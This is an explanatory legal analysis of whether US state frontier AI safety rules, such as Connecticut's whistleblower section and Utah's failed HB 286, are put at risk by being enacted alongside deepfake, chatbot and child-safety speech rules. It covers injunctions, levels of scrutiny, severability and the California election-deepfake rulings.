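# First Amendment risk to frontier AI rules enacted alongside deepfake and child-safety provisions

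## What are frontier provisions and speech rules, and how does a court block a statute?

US states have begun to write laws for the most capable AI models, and some put those rules in the same act as rules about chatbots, deepfakes or children online. For example, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) protects whistleblowers at companies that train very large models and, three sections later, regulates AI companions, which are chatbots that can keep up a relationship with their users.

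Suppose a legislature passes one act that contains a duty to report catastrophic risks and a rule about chatbots. A trade group sues over the chatbot rule, arguing that it violates the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. The worry is that the judge will agree and block the whole act, including the reporting duty, even though no one in the case objected to that duty.

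Something similar happened to a California child-safety law, the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which the legislature passed unanimously in 2022. The act regulates how online businesses treat children and their data. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued. A federal district judge twice blocked the entire act, including privacy protections that, by the state's account, NetChoice had not challenged individually. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, undid most of both orders, the second time in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026).

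### Two kinds of rule

A frontier provision is a statutory rule aimed at severe risks from the most capable AI models. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, consists largely of such rules. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country. The law (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and then follow it. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and none may retaliate against safety staff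 who warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed type, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

A speech rule restricts, labels or compels expression. One example is Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification," which took effect on August 1, 2026. The law bars website operators and software developers from letting users generate realistic images that add an intimate body part to a photo of an identifiable person, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Fines can reach $500,000 per violation.

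A bundled statute is an act that contains both frontier provisions and speech rules. A duty to publish a safety framework can be both, because frontier provisions are defined by their aim and speech rules by their effect on expression.

### Why free-speech law reaches companies and software

The First Amendment limits what the government may do, and its text protects speech without specifying whose, as Justice Antonin Scalia noted in his concurrence in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*, the 2010 case on corporate political spending. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* describes a suit against Character Technologies by the mother of a teenager who died by suicide, over her son's conversations with one of the company's chatbots. The company relied on Scalia's point in its defense. It also argued that even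 if a chatbot has no rights of its own, people have a right to receive its output. In response, the mother's lawyers cited, among other things, a 1980s decision about a talking cat.

The federal court in Florida allowed Character Technologies to assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's output but declined, at that early stage, to hold that the output was protected speech, according to the law firm Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* notes that settlements in the chatbot suits have left the question open, and takes the view that the First Amendment does cover chatbot output. Defenders of this view often compare chatbots to video games. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports one advocate citing *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants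 Association*, the 2011 Supreme Court decision that struck down California's limits on selling violent games to minors.

A rule that requires a company to publish information about its products regulates the company's own speech, whatever the legal status of the products' output. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), by two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, sets out this reasoning and applies it to both SB 53 and consumer-facing laws.

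### Content-based laws and the three levels of review

Once a law touches speech, a court asks whether it is content-based. The Supreme Court said in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) that a law is content-based if it applies to speech "because of the topic discussed or the idea or message expressed." For example, Montana's ban on undisclosed AI in political advertisements applies to synthetic footage in an ad about a candidate but not in an ad for toothpaste, because the topic is different. A federal judge blocked the ban in September 2026, as Charles reported in *Judge Blocks Montana From Enforcing This Law Against AI Deepfakes* (2026). A law can also count as content-based when its wording is neutral but the state cannot justify it without referring to what the speech says. The Congressional Research Service explains in *Free Speech* (2023) that courts distrust content-based laws because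 they can push particular ideas out of public debate.

Judges are even more wary of laws that favor one viewpoint. On March 31, 2026, in *Chiles v. Salazar*, the Supreme Court ruled 8-1 for a Colorado counselor who challenged the state's ban on "conversion therapy" for minors. *The First Amendment in Therapy* recounts that the lower courts had treated the ban as a regulation of professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally. The Supreme Court held that the ban regulates speech by viewpoint when applied to a counselor who only talks with clients. A state therefore cannot count on avoiding First Amendment scrutiny by labelling speech as conduct.

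How much a state must then prove depends on which of several tests the court picks.

Courts apply strict scrutiny by default to content-based laws. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. One that did is Minnesota's "revenge porn" statute, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2020, in part because the statute required both intent and a lack of consent and made exceptions for things like journalism.

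The *Central Hudson* test, named after a 1980 Supreme Court case, is an intermediate test for commercial speech such as advertising. The government's interest need only be substantial, but the law must directly advance that interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

The *Zauderer* test, from a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, is the lenient one. It applies to required commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. Such a disclosure must be reasonably related to a substantial government interest and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. Sokhansanj and Arnold observe that most disclosure laws survive once a court applies *Zauderer*, so the parties fight hard over whether it applies. They also find the law here less settled than a decade ago, because courts disagree about what counts as "commercial" and "uncontroversial."

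### The course of a suit

Companies and trade groups tend to sue before a law takes effect, because otherwise they must comply or risk fines. They usually sue the state's attorney general, the official who would enforce the law. A court blocks a statute by issuing an injunction, which orders that official not to enforce the law or some part of it, though the statute remains on the books.

The plaintiff normally wants that order at once, because a case can take years. Hence the preliminary injunction, which holds enforcement off while the case is still going on. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the plaintiff must establish four things:

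- it is likely to win on the merits, meaning the legal question itself;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- the balance of equities, roughly who would be hurt more, tips in its favor;
- an injunction is in the public interest.

In speech cases, the likelihood of winning is usually the most important factor, because the Supreme Court has long treated even a brief loss of First Amendment freedoms as irreparable harm. California barely contested the other three factors in either of its appeals in the NetChoice case.

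The challenge to Minnesota's nudification law shows that the other factors can still decide the matter. Elon Musk's company xAI, maker of the chatbot Grok, sued on July 27, 2026, and asked for emergency relief two days later, according to the timeline in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order, which would have lasted only until the court could hear the request for a preliminary injunction. On September 4 he refused the injunction too, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law's passage to sue. He also thought an injunction would harm the public more than going without one would harm xAI. He called the constitutional issues "complex," as MPR News reported in *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026), and left them for later. Mike Masnick objected in Techdirt's *Judge*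 (2026) that a speaker who takes three months to sue loses its rights just as irreparably as one who sues the next day.

xAI appealed the same day. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and its neighbors, halted the ban while the appeal runs. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, by the account of CBS News in *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. Nobody outside the court can tell whether the judges doubted the law or only disagreed with Frank about the delay. Any tally of "upheld" and "blocked" laws has to allow for cases like this one, in which the law was enforceable in September and unenforceable in October and no court had explained whether it was constitutional.

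Either side can appeal a ruling on a preliminary injunction before the case ends. The appeals court decides whether the trial judge abused their discretion, which includes applying the wrong legal standard. It can then send the case back, and the process can start over. In NetChoice's suit against California, the two sides were still litigating preliminary relief after more than three years. NetChoice sued in 2022 and won its first injunction in 2023, but the Ninth Circuit vacated most of that order in 2024. NetChoice returned to the district court with new arguments and won a second injunction, then lost most of that one in March 2026.

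If the case moves on, the state will often ask the judge to dismiss it. Minnesota has done so, arguing that xAI lacks standing and that the law is constitutional anyway. If the case survives, the parties gather evidence and then typically proceed to summary judgment, where the judge decides the case without a trial if there is no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. A plaintiff who wins at this stage can get a permanent injunction, and the loser can appeal again.

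### Facial and as-applied challenges

A plaintiff also has to choose how much of the law to challenge. The counselor in *Chiles* brought an as-applied challenge, asking the courts to rule on the ban as it affected her own talk therapy. Her victory does not directly help a therapist who uses physical interventions. NetChoice brought a facial challenge, asking the court to hold the California act invalid in general. It therefore had to show that the act's unconstitutional applications were substantial compared with its legitimate ones, as the Supreme Court required in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

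In challenging the Minnesota law, xAI points to pictures of shirtless men, medical illustrations and images that users make of themselves. Kathryn Tewson, a critic of both Musk and AI tools, reads the law as forbidding her from uploading a photo of herself in a sundress and asking Grok to put her in a bikini. Such examples help a facial challenge because they suggest that the law covers a good deal of harmless material. They would matter much less if xAI asked only whether Minnesota may punish it for the fake nudes that prompted the law.

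Facial challenges are harder to win than as-applied challenges but bring broader relief. NetChoice pleaded as-applied claims as well, but it devoted only one sentence of its second injunction motion to them. The Ninth Circuit then threw out the injunction against the whole act because NetChoice had not built a record of everything the act covers.

### Severability, and three questions to keep apart

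Severability is whether the valid parts of a statute stay in force after a court strikes down another part. State law governs this for state statutes. Many statutes, including SB 53, have a severability clause, which provides that the rest should stand if a part is held invalid. In California, such a clause creates a presumption in favor of saving the rest, but courts also ask whether the legislature would have passed the rest by itself.

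The worry about bundled statutes involves three separate questions. The first is whether a court would block the speech rule. The second is whether, if it did, the rest of the act would be blocked too. The third is whether a court could block the frontier provision on its own, even if the act contained no speech rule.

People often run these together, moving from "courts keep striking down deepfake laws" to "so the catastrophic-risk rules in the same act are in danger." The inference skips a step. The risk that comes from bundling is roughly a product:

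P(speech rule falls) × P(rest falls, given that the speech rule falls)

Suppose, for illustration, that a deepfake rule has a 70% chance of being struck down and that, if it is, there is a 10% chance that the rest of the act is struck down with it. Bundling then exposes the frontier provision to a 7% risk. Repeated court defeats for deepfake laws are evidence about the 70% figure but provide very little evidence about the 10% figure, which depends on the state's severability law and how the legislature drafted the act. A preliminary injunction complicates this estimate because a judge who gets severability wrong can still block the whole act until an appeals court steps in.

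The frontier provision could also be challenged on its own, and splitting the bill in two would not remove that risk. California's AB 2013 requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. It contains no deepfake or chatbot rule, but xAI still sued, arguing that the summaries are compelled speech. Judge Jesus Bernal denied a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026, but he applied *Central Hudson* instead of the less demanding *Zauderer* test and wrote that xAI might have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" as the case develops.

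## Which laws and bills combine the two?

In May 2026, Connecticut enacted a statute that combines frontier AI provisions with speech rules, two months after a similar bill died in the Utah House. The Connecticut act keeps the two in separate sections, but the Utah bill put some of them in the same sentences, so a court would have had a harder time removing the speech rules and leaving the rest.

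### What Connecticut's act contains

Connecticut's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (SB 5) has 39 sections, 16 of which regulate private businesses and employers. The other 23 deal with matters such as an online AI academy, teacher training and the state's own use of AI. The table sets out those 16 as enacted. Its last column is a judgment about whether a court would plausibly treat each part as regulating speech.

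| Part | Main duty | Starts | Enforcer | Regulates speech? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI subscriptions (section 1) | Give consumers written notice of the key terms and get their written acceptance | October 1, 2026 | Attorney general only | Yes, as a factual commercial disclosure |
| Frontier developers (section 2) | Do not punish whistleblowers; large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel by January 1, 2027 | October 1, 2026 | Attorney general | Barely |
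| AI companions (sections 4 to 6) | Respond to signs of suicide risk, disclose that the companion is not human, keep certain output from minors | January 1, 2027 | Attorney general only | Yes, heavily if chatbot output is speech |
| Employment tools (sections 7 to 14) | Tell workers and applicants when software helps decide about them | October 1, 2026, with the notices due from October 1, 2027 | Attorney general only, for the notices | Yes, as a factual disclosure |
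| Provenance data (section 15) | Embed data in AI-made images, audio and video that shows their origin | October 1, 2026 | Attorney general only | Yes, as a required label |
| Layoff notices (section 26) | Tell the Labor Department whether mass layoffs are related to AI | October 1, 2026 | None named | Slightly |
| Social media (section 39) | Limit personalized feeds for minors and show them a health warning | January 1, 2028 | The state and private plaintiffs | Yes, heavily |

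Section 2, the frontier provision, applies to any company doing business in the state that trains, or intends to train, a model above the computing threshold in California's SB 53. The company may not keep a policy or contract that lets it punish employees for reporting illegal conduct to the authorities. It also may not let managers retaliate against safety staff who reasonably believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers, which the act defines by the same revenue threshold as SB 53, must also give safety staff a way to report such dangers anonymously. They must keep the person who reported informed and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter, except for any director or officer accused in the report.

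*SB 5 in Five*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, points out that Connecticut adopted the vocabulary of the California and New York frontier laws but not their duties to publish a safety framework, issue transparency reports and report critical incidents. This omission is important under the First Amendment because a duty to publish is the part of a frontier law that most resembles compelled speech. Section 2 is mainly a rule about how employers treat their staff. It does require developers to tell their safety staff what their rights are, but employers already post similar notices under many labor laws.

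The penalty is light, at no more than $1,000 per violation, though the attorney general can also ask for an injunction. The section's definition of catastrophic risk depends on what a "frontier model" does, but the section never defines that term. The definition of a frontier developer makes its meaning fairly easy to guess.

The companion rules are much closer to regulating speech. Some compel the operator to speak. If a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human, the operator must tell users that it is an AI, and repeat this every hour to minors and every three hours to adults unless a written notice stays on the screen. The operator must also post its suicide-prevention protocol on its website. Other rules restrict what the chatbot may say. The operator needs measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human and, for users under 18, measures against romantic exchanges, excessive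 praise and displays of loneliness when the user wants to leave. The legislature meant to restrict a companion that tells a 15-year-old it will be miserable without her, but not one that explains photosynthesis to her. If chatbot output is protected speech, which courts have yet to settle, that distinction looks content-based because it depends on what the chatbot says.

Section 39, on social media, is probably the easiest part of the act to challenge. Before a platform shows a user a feed of posts chosen using data about that user, it must use reasonable methods to find out whether the user is a minor. Minors need a parent's consent to see such a feed. Exceptions include search results and posts from accounts the user follows. If the platform still cannot tell whether the user is a minor, it may treat the user as an adult. By default, minors get one hour of the personalized feed a day and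 no notifications about recommended posts between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m.

The platform must also display a warning, attributed to the Surgeon General, that social media "has not been proven safe for young users." On a user's first visit each day, the warning must cover at least three quarters of the screen for 30 seconds, and the user cannot dismiss it. A platform may exempt only users it has reasonably determined to be adults, so adults whose age it cannot establish would also see the warning. While the bill was pending, digital rights groups argued that the rule could not work unless platforms verified every user's age, CT Mirror (2026) reported.

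When Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5, similar rules in other states were already being challenged in court. The Future of Privacy Forum compared the law's one-hour limit to a Virginia rule and its warning to a Colorado rule, and judges had recently blocked both. Pluribus News reported that NetChoice, the trade group behind the California child-safety suit, had sued Minnesota over a similar warning label, calling it compelled speech.

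The remaining parts are milder. The provenance rule covers companies whose image, audio or video generators have more than a million monthly users. It requires them to mark the generator's output, so far as this is commercially and technically reasonable, in a way that is hard to remove. The rule regulates speech because it labels expression, but the label states only where a file came from and is the same whatever the file's subject, including political satire.

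The subscription and employment notices are also factual. For instance, a company selling AI subscriptions must disclose any limits it may put on the customer's use. An employer must name the software that will help it decide on an applicant and describe the personal data the software analyzes. A state would argue that the lenient *Zauderer* test covers all of these disclosures. The layoff notice is slightly harder to defend this way, because whether a layoff is "related to" AI can be a matter of opinion.

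The starting dates also matter because companies usually sue before a rule takes effect. The frontier section has been in force since October 2026, the companion rules begin in January 2027, and the social media rules begin a year after that. If a platform waited until late 2027 to challenge section 39, section 2 would already have applied to AI developers for more than a year. A judge who blocked the whole act at that point would suspend protections that employees might already be using.

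### How the legislature assembled it

The bill contained both the frontier section and the companion rules well before the final vote. The statement of purpose in the Connecticut General Assembly's bill history lists internal processes for frontier developers, rules for AI companions and rules for making synthetic content detectable, but does not mention social media.

On April 21, 2026, the day of the Senate vote, Senator James Maroney, the bill's main author, used a strike-all amendment to replace everything after the bill's opening formula. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026), the amendment added the social media part and replaced the old rules on synthetic content with the provenance rule. It also modified the frontier section, which was already in the bill. The social media part was identical to one in HB 5037, a bill backed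 by the governor that a committee had already approved separately.

Maroney told CT Mirror that the session was running out and the Senate had many AI bills waiting, so "we're trying to combine where we can." Several Republicans disliked the result. Senator Rob Sampson complained that he had only just received the bill and that it was the third or fourth complete rewrite in about a day. The Senate passed the bill 32-4, the House followed on May 1 by 131-17, and Lamont signed it on May 27.

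There was also a political reason to combine the provisions. Maroney's AI bill had passed the Senate the previous year but collapsed because Lamont threatened a veto. This time the bill included the governor's proposals on social media and chatbots, and his plan for a "sandbox" in which companies could test products under lighter rules. CT Mirror, reporting on the House vote, took this as a sign that Lamont would now have his legislation and Maroney's pass or fail together. The House had declined to vote on AI regulation in 2025, but with that agreement in place, it brought the bill to the floor.

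Bundling therefore probably helped Connecticut's frontier section become law. The evidence is indirect, since neither chamber voted on section 2 by itself, and some House Republicans said they supported the bill because the new version had addressed their concerns about small businesses. Lawyers could use this history on either side of a severability dispute, where courts often ask whether the legislature would have passed the rest of the act alone. A defender of section 2 could say that it was in the bill before the social media rules, and a challenger could answer that the bill reached the governor's desk only after those rules were added.

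### What the parts of the act share

Very little in the wording of section 2 depends on the rest of the act. It defines its own terms, including "foundation model", "frontier developer" and "catastrophic risk". There are no cross-references between section 2 and the other sections. The subscription, companion and layoff rules all use the definition of "artificial intelligence" in section 17, which sets up the AI academy, but section 2 does not.

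Enforcement divides in roughly the same place. A company that breaks the subscription, companion, employment-notice, provenance or social media rules commits an unfair or deceptive trade practice under Connecticut's general consumer law. Section 2 has its own civil penalty instead. The legislature gave the attorney general sole power to enforce most of the consumer rules. It left that limit out of section 39, so private plaintiffs can also sue over the social media rules, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. A platform that wins an injunction against the attorney general might still face suits from parents.

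Attorney General William Tong can bring cases under both section 2 and the speech rules, so a company that sued him over the companion rules would already have the right defendant if it also wanted section 2 blocked. It would still need a legal ground for blocking section 2. It could argue that the act cannot be divided, and the act has no severability clause to counter that argument.

### Utah's HB 286

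Utah's bill was stricter on frontier developers than Connecticut's act. According to the Model Republic newsletter, the bill's sponsor, Republican Representative Doug Fiefia, modeled it on California's SB 53. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would have required developers above the same computing power and revenue thresholds to write, follow and publish a "public safety plan" for catastrophic risks. The plan would have had to explain, among other things, how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft.

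Fiefia added a second plan, a "child protection plan," which the same developer would have had to write, follow and publish if it ran a chatbot with at least a million monthly users that minors were likely to use. It would have had to address the risk that the chatbot would behave toward a minor in a way that, in a human, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing injury, death or severe emotional distress. The plan would have applied to any general-purpose model behind the chatbot, including ones too small to count as frontier models.

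The two plans are separate duties in neighboring sections, with much of the same wording. What ties them together is the rest of the bill:

- A "covered risk" is either a catastrophic risk or a child safety risk, and a developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about covered risks.
- A "safety incident" is either a critical incident, such as the theft of a frontier model, or a chatbot's harmful behavior toward a minor. Large developers must report both kinds to the state within 15 days.
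- The whistleblower protections extend to employees who report a threat to the public or to a minor.
- One penalty clause covers everything outside the whistleblower part, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The bill's child-safety half could be challenged as a speech rule, because a chatbot harms a child mainly through what it says. A company assessing that risk would have had to judge its own product's speech and publish a summary of the judgment, which a trade group could call compelled speech on a disputed subject. The state could fairly reply that the bill did not tell companies what their chatbots may say. Each company would have written its own plan, and the state would have held the company to it. The catastrophic-risk half also called for publication, so it is open to the same argument, but an assessment of whether a model could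 help someone build a biological weapon is further from the contested questions about what children should hear.

No court had to decide, because the bill failed. A House committee approved it 8-0 on January 27, 2026 (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). On February 5, the House "circled" it, or put it on hold, on a motion by the Republican majority leader. A week later, the White House sent the Republican leader of the state Senate a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), saying that the administration was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable."

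Sources differ on whether the memo came before the House set the bill aside. Utah Public Radio (2026) puts the memo a few days earlier, but the action log in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a bill-tracking page, shows the House acting first. White House pressure could have played a part in either case, because Axios' *Scoop*, which revealed the memo, reported that federal officials had been urging Fiefia for about two weeks not to move the bill forward. The bill went back to the Rules Committee on March 3, and the House formally ended it on March 6 by striking its enacting clause.

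Free speech does not seem to have been the problem. Axios noted that the memo contained no legal argument, and Axios's source said the officials had not offered Fiefia any changes that would satisfy them. House Speaker Mike Schultz did give a reason, saying he could understand the administration's concern about states writing law that touches national security (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*). That concern fits the catastrophic-risk half of the bill far better than the half about children. In the same remarks, Schultz said the House would go ahead with a separate bill by Fiefia on companion chatbots.

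In Utah, the frontier provisions may have kept the child-safety ones from passing, which is the reverse of the usual worry about bundling. The separate chatbot bill, in which Fiefia detached child protection from frontier regulation, is a rough test of this, and the result is mixed. The bill passed the House 68-1 but failed in the Senate 12-15 on March 5 (PRIA, 2026), so the child-safety provisions might not have become law even without the frontier ones.

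California and New York passed their frontier acts, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, separately from their companion chatbot rules and California's provenance law. A court that struck down California's chatbot rules would therefore have no occasion to ask what should happen to SB 53. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which Model Republic describes as closely following SB 53, both contain the publication and incident-reporting duties that Connecticut left out. They compel more speech than Connecticut's section 2 does, so they are more exposed to a direct challenge. Connecticut's frontier provision compels the least speech, but it is in the same act as some of the rules most likely to end up in court.

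### Two degrees of bundling

The Connecticut and Utah texts show that bundling varies in degree. Legislators can put separate parts in one act or write one duty that covers both kinds of risk. Crossing out the speech rules and reading what is left is a simple way to tell which they have done.

In Connecticut, a judge who struck down the companion, provenance and social media sections would not need to edit section 2 to keep it. Section 2 would still protect the same employees at the same companies, with the same penalty.

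Deleting the section on child protection plans from Utah's bill would leave the public safety plan intact, but other parts of the bill would still refer to child safety. The definition of "covered risk" would still include child safety risks, so a developer would still be liable for misleading statements about them. The reporting duty would still cover a chatbot's harm to a minor, and the whistleblower part would still mention minors. Removing a few words could fix each of these, but judges differ in how willing they are to edit a statute phrase by phrase.

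A legislature could go further than Utah's drafters and require a single safety plan covering "severe risks to the public, including to children." If a court held that requirement invalid because of what it made companies say about children, it might have no separate phrase to strike. It would then have to either enforce the requirement only for catastrophic risks or block it entirely. HB 286 allowed for the narrower remedy because its severability clause covers invalid applications of a provision as well as invalid provisions. But the clause refers to a court's "final decision," and a preliminary injunction is not a final decision.

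## How did election deepfake laws fare in court?

Election deepfake laws have mostly fared badly in court. Federal judges have blocked such laws in California, Hawaii and Montana, though a first challenge to Minnesota's law failed. The California litigation is the most informative because one judge struck down two acts on different grounds and both times refused to leave any part of the act in force.

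In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political satire as "Mr Reagan," posted a mock campaign ad in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris called herself a "deep state puppet." The video's title said it was a parody. Elon Musk reposted it, and it gained more than 100 million views, according to *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), filed by Alliance Defending Freedom, a legal group that represents several of the challengers. Governor Newsom responded that the video should be illegal and promised to sign a bill within weeks.

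On September 17, he signed two, AB 2839 and AB 2655. Kohls sued within minutes, according to his lawyers in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). The satirical website The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, a California attorney who wanted to repost such material, filed their own challenge later that month, as Elordi reported in *Babylon Bee, Rumble Push Back Against California's Censorship of Satire*. X Corp., which owns the social network X, and the video platform Rumble also sued, and the court consolidated the cases.

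### What the two acts required

AB 2839 regulated the people who make and share deepfakes. It covered digitally created or altered audio and video that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. The act banned showing a candidate saying or doing something they never said or did if this was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of winning. It also banned fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines that were likely to undermine confidence in an election result.

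Anyone who received such material could sue for damages, even if it had not harmed them. The act made exceptions for candidates who made deepfakes of themselves and for satire and parody, but only if the material carried a disclaimer in text of a required size. It took effect immediately, seven weeks before the presidential election.

AB 2655 would have required platforms with at least a million users in California to give Californians a way to report deceptive election content and to answer each report within 36 hours. If a report was correct, the platform would have had 72 hours to remove the content or label it as manipulated, with the choice between the two depending mainly on how close the election was. Candidates, officials and government lawyers could have asked a court to order compliance, but not to award damages. Unlike AB 2839, the act exempted satire and parody without requiring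 a label, but it did not define either term.

The legislature knew AB 2655 was legally risky. A Senate committee predicted it would face a challenge under Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from most liability for what users post. The first version of the bill included a clause preserving platforms' Section 230 rights. Legislators deleted that clause from the next version, according to Alliance Defending Freedom.

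### The injunction of October 2, 2024

Kohls asked for a preliminary injunction against AB 2839 the day after he sued. John Mendez, a federal district judge in Sacramento, granted it on October 2, 15 days after Newsom signed the act. California did not appeal.

Mendez applied strict scrutiny because the act was content-based. It singled out speech about candidates and elections, and it distinguished between true and false speech. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections but thought the act went much further than it needed to. A politician whose reputation suffers from a fake can already sue under defamation or privacy law, for example.

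The labeling requirement for parody failed for a more practical reason. The letters had to be so large that the disclaimer would have filled the whole screen in many of Kohls's videos, covering up the satire.

In October, Mendez was more lenient toward AB 2839's separate disclosure rule for audio-only content, where letter size is irrelevant. He noted that this rule might be severable, but he had changed his mind by the following summer.

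### The ruling on AB 2839

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California issued its final ruling on AB 2839 on August 29, 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). Both sides had asked for summary judgment and agreed that at least strict scrutiny applied. Judge Mendez ruled for the challengers under the First Amendment and the California constitution's free-speech clause.

The judge objected to more than the act's focus on elections. He found that it discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that flattered one. He also found that it favored some speakers over others, because broadcasters and candidates could use deceptive material under easier conditions than ordinary users.

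California tried to avoid this analysis by comparing AB 2839 to laws against defamation and fraud, which courts have long allowed. Mendez thought the resemblance was too weak. Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie or suffered an injury, and only a person actually harmed can sue for defamation. AB 2839 required only that harm be likely, and it let almost any viewer sue.

The state did win one argument. Mendez again held that its interest was compelling, and he cited a real example, the robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary in which a fake Joe Biden told people not to vote. The act failed because California had not shown that less restrictive measures would not work. He suggested several that it might have tried:

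- a ban limited to false statements about when, where and how to vote;
- a ban limited to speech that actually intimidates voters or interferes with voting;
- a right to sue only for candidates whom a fake has actually harmed;
- public education, fact-checking and rebuttal.

The last suggestion is the most debatable. California's expert said that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for the government to counteract. The challengers' expert replied that tools such as Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts, already work at scale. A correction that arrives after election day does little to help a candidate who has lost, and neither expert could establish how often that would happen. But under strict scrutiny the state has to prove its case, so it loses if the evidence on both sides is thin.

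Mendez also found the act too vague. Whether a video harms a candidate's chances depends on who watches it. A fake in which a candidate calls for open borders could put off some voters and attract others. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the Harris parody, the video that started the dispute, was illegal under the act.

That answer also weakened California's argument that the challengers were not at risk because their work was obviously satire. A year earlier, the state had told the same court that a voter could have believed the Harris video was real.

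California asked Mendez to review the parody label under the less strict standard that courts apply to campaign finance disclosure rules. He refused, writing that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke." Relying on *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision about social media companies, he said that even a pure transparency rule gets strict scrutiny if it compels noncommercial speech. A frontier AI developer could cite the same decision against a duty to publish a safety framework, and the state would answer that such a document is commercial speech.

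Connecticut's provenance rule looks safer than California's parody label because embedded data doesn't have to cover any of the picture and the rule applies regardless of subject. The Surgeon General's warning in the same Connecticut act looks considerably less safe.

The ruling also upheld a facial challenge to the act. California argued that *Moody v. NetChoice* required the court to weigh the act's valid applications against its invalid ones. Mendez answered that a law whose text discriminates by topic and viewpoint does so in every application, so there was little to weigh. He added that the invalid applications would regularly outweigh the valid ones. On this reasoning, a challenger needs a much smaller record than NetChoice did in the child-safety case if the defect is in the law's text.

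### Why nothing in AB 2839 survived

AB 2839 had a severability clause, so its audio-only disclosure rule and its parody label could potentially survive even if the rest of the law was struck down. To save the parody label, California proposed dropping the letter-size requirement so that the label would no longer cover the screen.

Mendez considered how the audio and parody rules would work without the general ban. The audio rule was in the part of the act about candidates who portray themselves, so it would have applied only to them. The parody rule would have required labels from comedians but not from malicious impersonators, and California had not explained why it had a special interest in labelling parody. Either rule would therefore also have failed strict scrutiny, because it singled out certain speakers without a good reason.

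He relied on a Ninth Circuit precedent from 2007, under which "severance is inappropriate if the remainder of the statute would still be unconstitutional."

On Mendez's reading, AB 2839 contained no valid rules, so refusing to sever did not strike down valid rules along with invalid ones, as it could in a bundled statute. Every part of the law regulated the same kind of political speech and used the same definition of "materially deceptive" content. His refusal is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to a provision like Connecticut's whistleblower section, which has its own definitions and does not regulate political speech.

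However, the reasoning does give drafters one reason for caution, because a rule can lose its justification when a court strikes down a related rule, even if its own wording is untouched. Both of the smaller rules looked worse after the court struck down the ban. While California banned most election deepfakes, letting parody through with a label made sense. Without the ban, the label burdened only parody. This could happen to a frontier provision only if the state's reason for it depended on the accompanying speech rule. It is hard to see how striking down a chatbot rule would weaken the case for a duty to protect safety staff from retaliation.

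The injunction protects only the named plaintiffs, so California could in principle still enforce AB 2839 against someone else, though that person could cite Mendez's ruling in their defense.

### AB 2655 and Section 230

On August 5, 2025, Mendez held from the bench that Section 230 preempts AB 2655, without ruling on free speech. Preemption means that a state law is unenforceable under the Constitution because it conflicts with federal law, regardless of the state's reasons for passing it.

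Section 230 bars a state from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) sets out the Ninth Circuit's three-part test: the defendant must provide an interactive computer service, such as a social network; the claim must treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker; and the information must come from someone else. Nobody disputed that X and Rumble host other people's posts, so the case depended on whether AB 2655 treated them as publishers.

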